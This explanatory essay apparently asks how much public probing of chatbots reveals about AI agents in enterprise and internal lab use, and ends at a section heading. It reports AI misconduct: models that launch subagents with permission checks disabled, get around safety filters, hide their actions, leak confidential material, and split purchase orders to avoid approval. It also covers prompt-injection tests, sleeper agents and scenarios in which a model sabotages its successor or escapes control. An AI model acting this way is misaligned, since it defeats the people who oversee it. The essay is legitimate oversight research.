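# AI Behavior in Agentic, Enterprise and Internal Deployments That the Public Cannot See

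## What public probing of chatbots can and cannot reach

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. The most familiar form is the chatbot, which anyone can message. The same models also work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a command line or a company database, so they can change things outside the conversation. Much agent work happens inside businesses, and some inside the companies that build the models, where outsiders cannot observe it.

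Members of the public unofficially audit chatbots by trying strange, hostile or everyday inputs and posting the responses. Other people then repeat the experiment and compare results. This practice, crowd probing, needs no special skill and no permission from the developer (the company that trained the model). The closest term in the research literature is "everyday algorithm auditing". *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for cases where users detect, understand and interrogate problematic machine behavior during ordinary use. Crowd probing is slightly broader because it also includes people who deliberately look for problems.

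Shen and colleagues argued that formal audits miss critical problems that often surface only when people start using a system in earnest. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) likewise reports that expert-led audits often miss serious issues that everyday users quickly detect after release. Shen and colleagues based their argument on a handful of real cases, which are enough to show that users catch problems experts miss, but not to estimate how often.

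On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and users were soon posting screenshots of the chatbot praising almost anything. Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, described a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that its tests had generally looked good, that a trial with a small number of users had gone well, and that it had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

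The public deserves only part of the credit for catching the fault, because OpenAI was monitoring its own usage data over the same weekend. The fault was also easy to catch, because it was obvious in single replies to ordinary messages and 500 million people used the product every week.

### A model and its configuration

A chatbot consists of a model and a configuration, which is everything around the model that shapes what it does: instructions, tools, permissions, memory, data and safeguards. OpenAI first addressed the flattery by changing the configuration. Late on the Sunday, it edited ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model and that the user usually does not see. OpenAI said this quickly removed much of the harm. On the Monday, it began restoring the older version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory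 of a user had sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a clearer example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with its September release, describes them as two configurations with identical weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). Fable 5.1 is generally available, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organizations.

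The safeguards can even change which model answers. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model may take over. Anthropic reports a test of coding agents against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read. Of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, the older Claude Opus 4.8 had served 95%. Attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time against that older model and never in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Anyone who had posted those transcripts as evidence about Fable 5.1 would mostly have been describing something else. (The test consisted of attacks, so the share says nothing about how often an ordinary user meets the older model.)

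Developers face a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic's alignment testing looks for behavior such as lying and trying to escape a restricted environment. Anthropic writes that this testing focuses largely on the model itself, with a variety of tools and system prompts, rather than on products such as the Claude app and its coding agent, Claude Code. Readers of the published results therefore learn less about the configuration a particular customer runs than about the underlying model.

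Suppose a piece of payment software fails a test, and the same weights get the job of fixing it in three different places.

In a chatbot, a user pastes an error message and the model suggests a fix. A bad suggestion has no effect until the user acts on it.

A coding agent inside a company can read the whole code base, run commands and edit files. If the agent's permissions (what it technically can read, change, send or delete) allow it, a bad repair might reach paying customers before any employee has read it. The company is a deployer, an organization that uses a developer's model in its own systems.

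Inside a laboratory, the software an agent fixes may be the code that trains or tests the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says such an agent may have access to proprietary code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other AI systems it can use. Employees may be able to rewrite its system prompt. Laboratories also often use "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. A bad repair could spoil the safety tests of a future model, and Anthropic's own analysis of sabotage risk gives deliberate or inadvertent changes to safety research results as an example. Kwon and Casper do not claim to know how often one agent has all of this access, and nobody outside the laboratories can count.

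### Which settings are hidden, and from whom

Five sorts of setting lie partly or wholly beyond the reach of crowd probing.

| Setting | Who can reach it | What an outsider lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with real permissions | Anyone can buy many of the agents; only the deployer's staff can run one with the deployer's permissions | The live systems that the agent can change, and the record of what it did there |
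| Enterprise integrations, which connect a model to a company's mail, files or customer records | The deployer's staff | The company's data, and the links between its systems |
| Persistent memory, information kept from earlier sessions and fed back to the model in later ones | Each user, within their own account | Other people's histories, and the months it takes to build up a similar one |
| Custom system prompts | The operator who wrote the prompt; users meet only its effects | The text, and the chance to change a line and compare the results |
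| Internal deployment, the use of a model for real work only within the company that developed it | The developer's staff, and any outside assessor it admits | The permissions, the safeguards, sometimes the model, and sometimes the knowledge that it exists |

The public can only partly test how memory and system prompts affect a chatbot. Anyone can chat with an assistant for weeks, or write a system prompt and see what it does, but they cannot reproduce a stranger's history or a bank's instructions. This makes the evidence they do have harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than its other recent models to state a known falsehood because a system prompt tells it to, provided the falsehood seems fairly harmless. A customer who catches a company's assistant in such a falsehood can post the screenshot, but nobody can tell from the screenshot alone whether the model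 or the operator's instructions produced it.

Settings differ in who can access them. Anyone who pays can use Fable 5.1. Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to Claude Enterprise customers, but only a deployer's own staff can see what it finds in their company's code. Vetted users of Mythos 5.1 fall between these two groups, since an individual who passes the vetting gets more access than an ordinary subscriber without joining a deployer.

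Some models are available only to the developer's staff. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains but does not intend to release. Staff still use it heavily. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's researchers use it to write software, generate AI training data and automate other engineering tasks.

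This is a change from earlier in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model and, according to Anthropic, the one its staff used most. The public could talk to the same model, though without the same tools. The public cannot talk to Model 2, and learned that it existed because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

Most hidden settings are less closed off than that. The public can buy access to agents, and a subscriber can run one on a throwaway project and post the mistakes it makes. Often the subscriber lacks only the permissions and data the agent would have in the hidden setting. OpenAI has some evidence, from work it did for its own purposes, on how much a home-made imitation loses without them.

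OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model in place of the old one to see how the new model responds. This is fairly simple for ordinary chat but harder for agents, because their actions need something to act on and OpenAI did not want to run the new model on live systems. Instead, a second language model simulated the tools, generating what a file or command would have returned. The team worked from 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used agents based on GPT-5.4.

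The team then asked a discriminator to tell simulated runs from real ones. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the team gave the simulating model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of real tool responses and read-only connections. All of these are private, so an outsider's simulations would be closer to the first, less realistic ones. I would not rely too heavily on this comparison, because the discriminator judged realism, not conduct, and a crude simulation may still reveal the behavior that matters.

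Outsiders come much closer with ordinary chat. OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection available to outside auditors. Its estimates of how often bad behavior would occur were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. But OpenAI concedes that outside evaluators generally cannot access evidence from real use, because the conversations are private.

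### The arithmetic of finding a rare behavior

Suppose a behavior occurs in a fraction p of tries. One try misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one try reveals it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 tries, a crowd making 50,000 tries has about a 99.3% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that tries the same system 200 times before switching it on has about a 2% chance. Crowds are good at finding rare behaviors because they make so many tries, and this costs the developer nothing.

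A crowd needs roughly 3/p tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior, or 30,000 in this example. If 50,000 tries turn up nothing, one can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 6 in 100,000 for that configuration and mix of inputs.

The formula overstates the chance that a real crowd will expose a behavior, because someone has to recognize it and bother to post it. If that happens for one occurrence in a hundred, the effective rate drops to one in a million, and the same 50,000 tries have only about a 5% chance of producing a public report. Flattery was easy to recognize, but a slight bias in how a model ranks job applicants might not be visible in any single conversation.

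Tries also differ in how likely they are to produce the behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each input its own probability, p_i, so the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p_i). This matches the formula above when the probabilities are equal, but they are usually far from equal, and a few inputs often account for much of the risk. A hundred people with unusual jobs and questions may therefore learn more than ten thousand people who paste in the same popular prompt.

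Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from small samples. They used 900 inputs to predict the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. But they assumed that both samples came from the same distribution of inputs, and they note that real deployment may differ from testing. Their method supports using a few chats to estimate risk across many chats, but not to estimate the risk from an agent with access to a payroll system.

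Developers can also miss behavior because it is rare. OpenAI says that its replay method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of catching such a failure in that sample is just under 10%.

The public makes no tries in a hidden setting, so n is zero there. Since (1 − p)^0 = 1, the public has no chance of discovering a behavior in that setting, whatever p is and however many millions of people use the chatbot. Their tries on the chatbot are informative about the hidden setting only to the extent that behavior carries over between the two configurations, which has to be tested by experiment.

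Some agent behavior cannot appear in a chatbot because the chatbot lacks the means for it. Anthropic, monitoring its own internal use, found cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents (helpers to which an agent hands part of its task) with permission checks disabled. Together with cases of working around safety filters and faulty permission controls, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A crowd of 50,000 using the same agents might well have caught something that occurs at close to that rate, but could not have found this behavior in a chatbot that cannot launch subagents.

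Use inside an AI laboratory can expose failures that tests miss, much as public use did with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures the company's existing tests had not captured, and that the company paused access. Because this use was internal, finding the failures depended on the employees who used the model and whatever monitoring OpenAI had in place.

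## The case that the most consequential behavior is out of public sight

Some researchers think that watching chatbots misses the AI behavior that matters most. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, made this case at length in April 2025. Its *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) covers highly advanced systems used inside the companies that develop them, and calls the governance of these systems a "critical blind spot". That August, Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney made the argument to American policymakers in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), complaining that politicians were debating chatbots and deepfakes while the most advanced AI was being developed in private. Kwon and Casper added in January 2026 that the public should care about internal use even if every released product is safe, because internal use is "upstream" of the products.

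Their shared argument has four premises:

1. Companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before anyone else gets them.
2. Inside the company, the models run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions.
3. The models do work that shapes later models.
4. No complaint, press report or competitor's test reveals what they do.

If all four hold, the behavior with the largest consequences happens where the public cannot observe it.

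### How long the strongest models stay inside

The best-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7, but let only a small group of partner organizations use it. The general public first got a model of the same class on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5 (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). By then, Anthropic's staff had been working with Mythos-class models for fifteen weeks.

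OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says the internal period has since become shorter, citing three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5. But a footnote adds that three weeks is only how long METR, an outside evaluator, had access to the model. OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer, so the comparison is weak evidence that the internal period is getting shorter.

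Acharya and Delaney expected the gap to widen, because a company whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell that model to its rivals. Anthropic gave a different reason for keeping Mythos Preview private, saying the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. It offered access to organizations that maintain important software so that they could fix the flaws first. The AI Frontiers essay had recommended using the delay this way, as an "adaptation buffer". The four premises leave out this benefit of keeping a model internal.

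### What changes inside the company

Helpful-only models are not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and they lack the filters that released models usually have. Testers need them because if a model declines to help with a virology problem, nobody learns whether it could have helped. In a virology trial, for instance, Anthropic compared people assisted by a helpful-only Mythos Preview with people who had Claude Opus 4.6 or no AI model.

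Delaney and colleagues warn that helpful-only models make misuse by insiders much easier, which is a good reason to control who can use them. But the uses Anthropic has documented are tests, and they do not show that staff use these models for everyday engineering work.

Kwon and Casper compare internal with external deployment along six dimensions:

| Dimension | Model released to customers | Model used only inside |
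|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Trained to refuse harmful requests, with filters and usage limits | Fewer safeguards, sometimes helpful-only, with the ability to run code and start training runs |
| Access | Metered and logged use through a fixed interface | Staff can rewrite the system prompt and change the tools; models can call on other models |
| Work | Serves customers, with limited access to sensitive data | Automates AI research, plans strategy, analyzes detailed user data |
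| Visibility | Users, researchers, journalists and rivals can all report on it | Outsiders learn what the company chooses to disclose |
| Boundaries | Distinct versions that customers need to stay stable | Continual retraining, branching and connection to other systems |
| Accountability | Public problems often lead to improvements | No outside pressure |

The middle column fits chatbots better than it fits the agents that companies now sell, which can run code and change a customer's live systems. The table's rows on configuration and work therefore partly contrast chatbots with agents.

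The right-hand column also understates the safeguards on internal use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while several teams tested it, then automatically monitored the model's work. A company can drop the filters that stop people from misusing a model and still add checks on what the model does on its own.

The evidence on permissions is firmer. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes extensive use of Mythos Preview as an autonomous agent, sometimes without frequent human involvement. Although the model could not manage access controls, Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions in the company's risk analysis. Anthropic also concluded that limited permissions alone could not rule out any of the routes to harm.

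### Models that help build models

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview in research, model training, data generation and security, and on the safeguards for released products. OpenAI's researchers similarly used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

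A fault in this work could persist after the model that caused it is no longer in use. Anthropic considered several ways this might happen, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding backdoors in code, or poisoning its successors' training data. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for its previous models.

It is harder to establish how much these models change the pace of research. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research, defined as compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in this judgment than it had been for any earlier model. It attributed the model's unusually large gains to causes other than AI speeding up research.

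Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper count only systems that no one outside the developer can use, as does Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if outsiders can also use it.

Under the exclusive definition, a model that maintains training code stops being internally deployed on the day it goes on sale, even if it keeps doing the same work. Kwon and Casper's opening examples include Claude Code, which anyone can buy, configured to work on Anthropic's own software. The wider definition suits the third premise better. It also makes the first premise less important, since a model can do hidden work long after its release.

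### Apollo's scenarios

*AI Behind Closed Doors* is mainly concerned with two ways this could end badly. In the first, a company loses control of its own research:

1. The company gives its strongest model a large role in AI research, with access to training systems and model weights.
2. The model has goals its developers did not intend, and behaves well when they test it.
3. The model uses its access to pursue those goals, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
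4. The successor inherits the problem, and people lose the ability to correct it.

In April 2025, there was public evidence for part of step 1. Google had said the previous October that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code and that engineers reviewed it. Having AI write code for engineers to review is some way short of giving a model a large role in research.

The evidence for step 2 came from experiments and tests. In 2024, researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests and misbehaved only under specific conditions. This showed that tests can miss a hidden flaw, but the researchers had planted the flaw deliberately. OpenAI's o1 exploited bugs in ways its creators did not anticipate, which is evidence that it took unwanted shortcuts but much weaker evidence that it had a lasting hidden goal.

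Steps 3 and 4 were projections, and so were Acharya and Delaney's versions of them in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*. In those, a model makes rogue copies of itself on company servers, leaks itself outside the company, or corrupts the development of later models.

A year later, Anthropic reported that its automated monitoring of Mythos Preview had found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. It did find reckless shortcuts on tasks set by staff, and a few attempts by early versions to conceal what they had done. This is some evidence against steps 3 and 4 for that model, although a model that was good enough at deception would evade the monitoring.

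In Apollo's second scenario, the models may do what the company wants. They automate AI research, each generation speeds up work on the next, and the company pulls far ahead before outsiders notice. A small group then has power that no government or competitor can check. When Apollo described this scenario, companies were already using AI to help with research, but runaway progress and concentration of power were projections.

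Acharya and Delaney's AI Frontiers essay adds the risk of theft, which also doesn't depend on the model misbehaving. A foreign government that wants the best American model has to steal it while it is still internal, because a model is already months old when it is released. The essay cites a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. Acharya and Delaney also doubt that competition will fix the problem, because strong security is expensive, slows a company down, and partly benefits its rivals.

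The essay also warns that internal models may be untrustworthy, either because someone sabotaged them or because training taught them to cheat. That warning is relevant to whether the public is missing important behavior, while the risk of theft, though serious, has little to do with it.

### What gets out

Kwon and Casper state the fourth premise more absolutely than the others. They write that a released product draws user reports, independent analysis, media coverage and scrutiny from competitors whether or not its developer cooperates, while internal deployment "generates no such signals".

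Much stays hidden from the public. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose three things that nobody can learn by questioning a chatbot: how long their internal models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to these models.

But "no signals" is too strong. After a data leak, Fortune reported in March 2026 that Mythos existed, before Anthropic had announced it. In July 2025, according to Acharya and Delaney, a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Outsiders can learn from such leaks that a model exists, and may even be able to try it, but they can't learn what it has been doing for the company.

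Occasionally, the behavior itself leaves a public trace. During a test, an early version of Mythos Preview posted details of what it had done on publicly accessible websites without being asked. An early version also publicly posted material it was preparing for an employee, who had not wanted it made public. Anthropic's monitoring found other, very rare cases in which early versions and the final model showed employees confidential information by putting it on web pages that outsiders could open. Anthropic says the pages from the test were hard to find. A stranger who found one would also have had to work out that an unannounced model had written it.

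### High stakes and unknown rates

The argument's premises show that a model inside a laboratory could do something consequential and that outsiders would probably miss it, but they do not show how often this happens. This gap weakens the argument more than the occasional leak does.

Suppose a public product performs a million tasks and fails at one in every thousand, causing $10 of damage each time, or $10,000 in total. An internal agent performs only 10,000 tasks, but each failure causes $1 million of damage. If it fails once in a million tasks, its expected damage is also $10,000. The internal agent is the bigger problem only if it fails more often than that, so comparing the two requires knowing its failure rate as well as the damage per failure.

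Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of Mythos Preview. Its monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning its conduct best matched what its developers intended, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous climbs.

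A developer with far better information than the public thinks higher stakes can outweigh a falling failure rate. That supports the people worried about internal use, but it is still a judgment about risk. The actual incidents were much less serious than Apollo's scenarios. In one, a model that was supposed to stop one evaluation job also shut down other researchers' jobs.

People who hold this view can reply that the missing failure rates are part of their complaint. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the models perform, and Kwon and Casper point out that incident reports cover failures without showing the ordinary operations that preceded them. Anthropic's percentages are self-reported and cover only the use it monitored and the behavior its monitoring recognized, and other companies may publish less.

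They can also point to Mythos Preview, whose most concerning behavior emerged only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review had missed it. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff. A small trial with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents. The trial was too small to be strong evidence, but it suggests that a few outsiders with access will not necessarily find what employees find.

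Nearly all the significant incidents, including the most severe, involved early versions of Fable 5, and Anthropic changed the training several times before it settled on the final model. Someone who tested the released model in June therefore could not have found out what the early versions had done in Anthropic's systems that spring.

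## The case that public use still reveals most of what matters

Developers often serve the same trained model to the public and to private customers. Any tendency the model has to flatter people or cut corners comes largely from its weights, so it may appear wherever those weights are used. On this view, private deployment changes what a model can access more than how it tends to behave, and the millions of people who use the public version learn a lot about the private ones.

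In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior, such as deception, and found little of it. Anthropic then wrote that Fable 5 would show a similar level because the two are the same underlying model. Crowd probing relies on the reverse inference, from the public model to the restricted one.

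According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back on the older Claude Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5, the restricted model. So most of the time, members of the public are effectively using Mythos 5, and they get a notice when a fallback happens. But the fallbacks cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, where bad conduct by Mythos 5 could do the most damage.

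### A habit that spread between configurations

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of a behavior spreading. In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that its use of "goblin", mostly in strange metaphors, had risen 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1.

OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with its own system prompt. A reward signal meant to encourage a nerdy style in training had favored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. One likely reason is that developers reuse a model's answers as training data, which can reinforce a habit in other settings. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy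 personality, yet OpenAI's employees immediately noticed it mentioning goblins when they tested it in Codex.

A user who spotted the goblins in ChatGPT had therefore found something that also affected a coding agent, but might have badly misjudged how common it was. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Goblins are also only a matter of style, and controlled experiments are needed to learn whether riskier conduct carries over from chat to tools.

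### Why crowds notice what experts miss

Research on everyday auditing began with older algorithms. For *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases in which users had found harmful behavior in systems such as search engines, translation tools and credit scoring. They studied four of the cases in depth, using discussion threads and news coverage.

In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's automatic cropping showed only him. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Other users joined in, and one put Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the cause, but the preview still showed him after a tester swapped the two men's ties. Twitter said it had tested the system for bias before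 using it.

Shen and colleagues give several reasons why experts miss problems. People use a system in ways its makers did not foresee. Some behavior appears, or looks harmful, only in a particular social setting. Testers may also lack the background to recognize a problem. One team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, then learned after release that it labeled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

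The amount of attention a user complaint gets is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Small business owners accused Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that declined to buy advertising, which led to almost 700 lawsuits, but nobody proved the accusation. Booking.com users correctly found that a hotel with the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10, but few people noticed. Shen and colleagues also started from high-profile cases they already knew, so their collection favors audits that attracted attention.

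In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 university students to look for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The students submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people", which were much better quality. Ten professionals who evaluate generative AI reviewed the students' work and found it useful.

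The students mostly focused on race and gender, which accounted for 37% and 32% of the 205 labels they used for affected groups, even though the software pointed out neglected topics. Students who viewed more worked examples reported more problems per prompt, but often submitted close variations on the examples, so the number of prompts a crowd tries can overstate how widely it searches. The study does not show how well users do without help, because all the students used the researchers' software. It also does not show whether users do better than experts. *MIRAGE* (Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a smaller trial, likewise suggests that comparison helps. When its five participants compared several image models, they noticed biases they had missed with one.

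Many public posts taken together can also reveal a pattern that no single post shows. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) sorted 137,154 Reddit posts by 89,346 users into topics and tracked how each topic's share changed around model releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method could have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before the flattery episode.

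But nobody was using that method in 2024. The posts are also better evidence of how people use ChatGPT and feel about it than of what the model did, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated.

Social media is best at exposing faults that people want to post about. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that the flattery seemed to affect everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Reports of a duller fault that affects only a few people may never spread. Dai and colleagues propose a permanent channel that collects individual reports and looks for patterns, much as American health agencies do for vaccine side effects.

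Organized public testing can direct people to neglected problems, but so far it has been small. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise in late 2024 that enrolled 457 people to test the safeguards of three language models. Any adult living in the United States could join.

### Building the hidden setting at home

The public can now use AI models outside chatbots. Anyone with a developer account can write a system prompt, attach tools and watch what the model does with them. Coding agents are also widely used. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, about a fifth of them office workers rather than developers.

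Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, give outsiders even more control. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one with any instructions, tools and permissions, or retrain it. But their findings apply most directly to that model, and a company's agent may run on a different one.

Free software gives the public access to many of the features of private agents. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, memory and tools. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers used it to build six agents with persistent memory, Discord accounts and unrestricted access to a command line. The agents also handled their own email, though they needed a lot of human help to set up the accounts. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw as highly representative of current agents, because companies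 often build private agents by copying or adapting open-source projects like it.

Outsiders can occasionally inspect the original configuration. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* recounts that in April 2026 the academic Ethan Mollick posted a line from Codex's system prompt that OpenAI had added to suppress mentions of goblins. OpenAI then published a command that starts Codex without that line, so users could compare the two versions.

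### Rebuilding is different from observing

All this supports the claim that outsiders can rebuild a configuration, but it does not show that they can observe the original. They can use a rebuilt system to learn what a system of that kind might do, but they need records or witnesses to learn what a particular company's system did on a given day.

Take a manufacturer whose agent orders parts. The agent can place orders of up to $5,000 by itself, and a manager must approve anything larger. An outsider who wants to know how such an agent behaves could imitate some of the system:

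| Part of the system | What an outsider can imitate | What the outsider lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same weights, if they are on sale | Confirmation of which model the company uses |
| System prompt | Plausible instructions for a purchasing agent | The company's wording |
| Permissions | A mock ordering system with a $5,000 limit | The real permissions, including any that staff granted by mistake |
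| Live data | Invented suppliers, prices and stock levels | The real contracts and the errors in them |
| Colleagues' habits | Scripted replies from a pretend manager | Knowledge of who approves orders without reading them |
| Months of history | An invented memory file | What the agent has recorded about past orders |

The outsider asks the imitation to buy $12,000 worth of parts urgently while the manager is away. In some runs, it places three orders of $4,000 each, which avoids needing approval. This gives any company with a similar agent a reason to check its orders. The outsider can also repeat the test hundreds of times, changing one instruction at a time to find the cause, which the manufacturer could not safely do with real money.

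But the outsider still doesn't know whether the manufacturer's agent has ever split an order. Its real instructions may forbid it. Or the real agent may split orders every week, even if the imitation never does, because its memory contains six months of small orders that nobody questioned. An employee with access to the order records could find out in an afternoon.

Research on everyday auditing counts against the argument for rebuilding deployments. Shen and colleagues argued that ordinary users find problems experts miss partly because the social conditions of real use are difficult or even infeasible to simulate. An outsider imitating a purchasing department would also struggle to reproduce those conditions. The employees who work with the agent are its everyday users, and they may be the only people who can audit it in this way.

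### OpenAI's case for learning from release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, makes iterative deployment part of the company's official approach to safety. This means releasing increasingly capable systems in steps and learning from each one. OpenAI said it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, today's systems would teach people little about the dangerous one, and developers should treat them with great caution as practice. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If so, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

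OpenAI cited GPT-2, which it initially withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse, as an example of its old approach. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in that decision and disputed this account. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). In his view, this was already iterative deployment and did not depend on expecting a sudden leap.

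Brundage was more concerned about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was implying it would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding a model back, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Its original statement says it might restrict a future model if the risks outweighed the benefits, but leaves the detailed release criteria to a separate policy.

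Brundage and OpenAI agree that people learn from releases, so his objection is mostly about how cautiously to make them. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a problem with the learning itself. He told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ significantly from earlier ones. Larger changes make the public's experience with an old model less useful for predicting how the new one will behave.

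Learning this way also exposes the people doing the testing to harm. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, warned that the public might encounter harmful behavior before the developer had fully dealt with it. That happened within two months, when the GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT. Users exposed the flattery, but only after some had received bad advice.

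### Models the public cannot use

The case for relying on public use does not hold well for models that nobody outside the developer can try. The shared-weights argument works only once a developer has released the weights in some form. The public had no access to a model of Mythos Preview's class until June 2026, and may never get access to Anthropic's Model 2. There may be more such cases, since OpenAI said in 2025 that it might limit a risky model to trusted users, or keep the model and release only the tools it develops.

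Outsiders can still guess how a new model will behave from earlier ones. Mentions of goblins became more common from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5's training data contained many examples, so an attentive ChatGPT user might have predicted that GPT-5.5 would mention them too. New behavior is harder to predict, as OpenAI found when its staff used the long-running model. OpenAI said the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, although this deployment was internal.

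## The case for relying on people who have access

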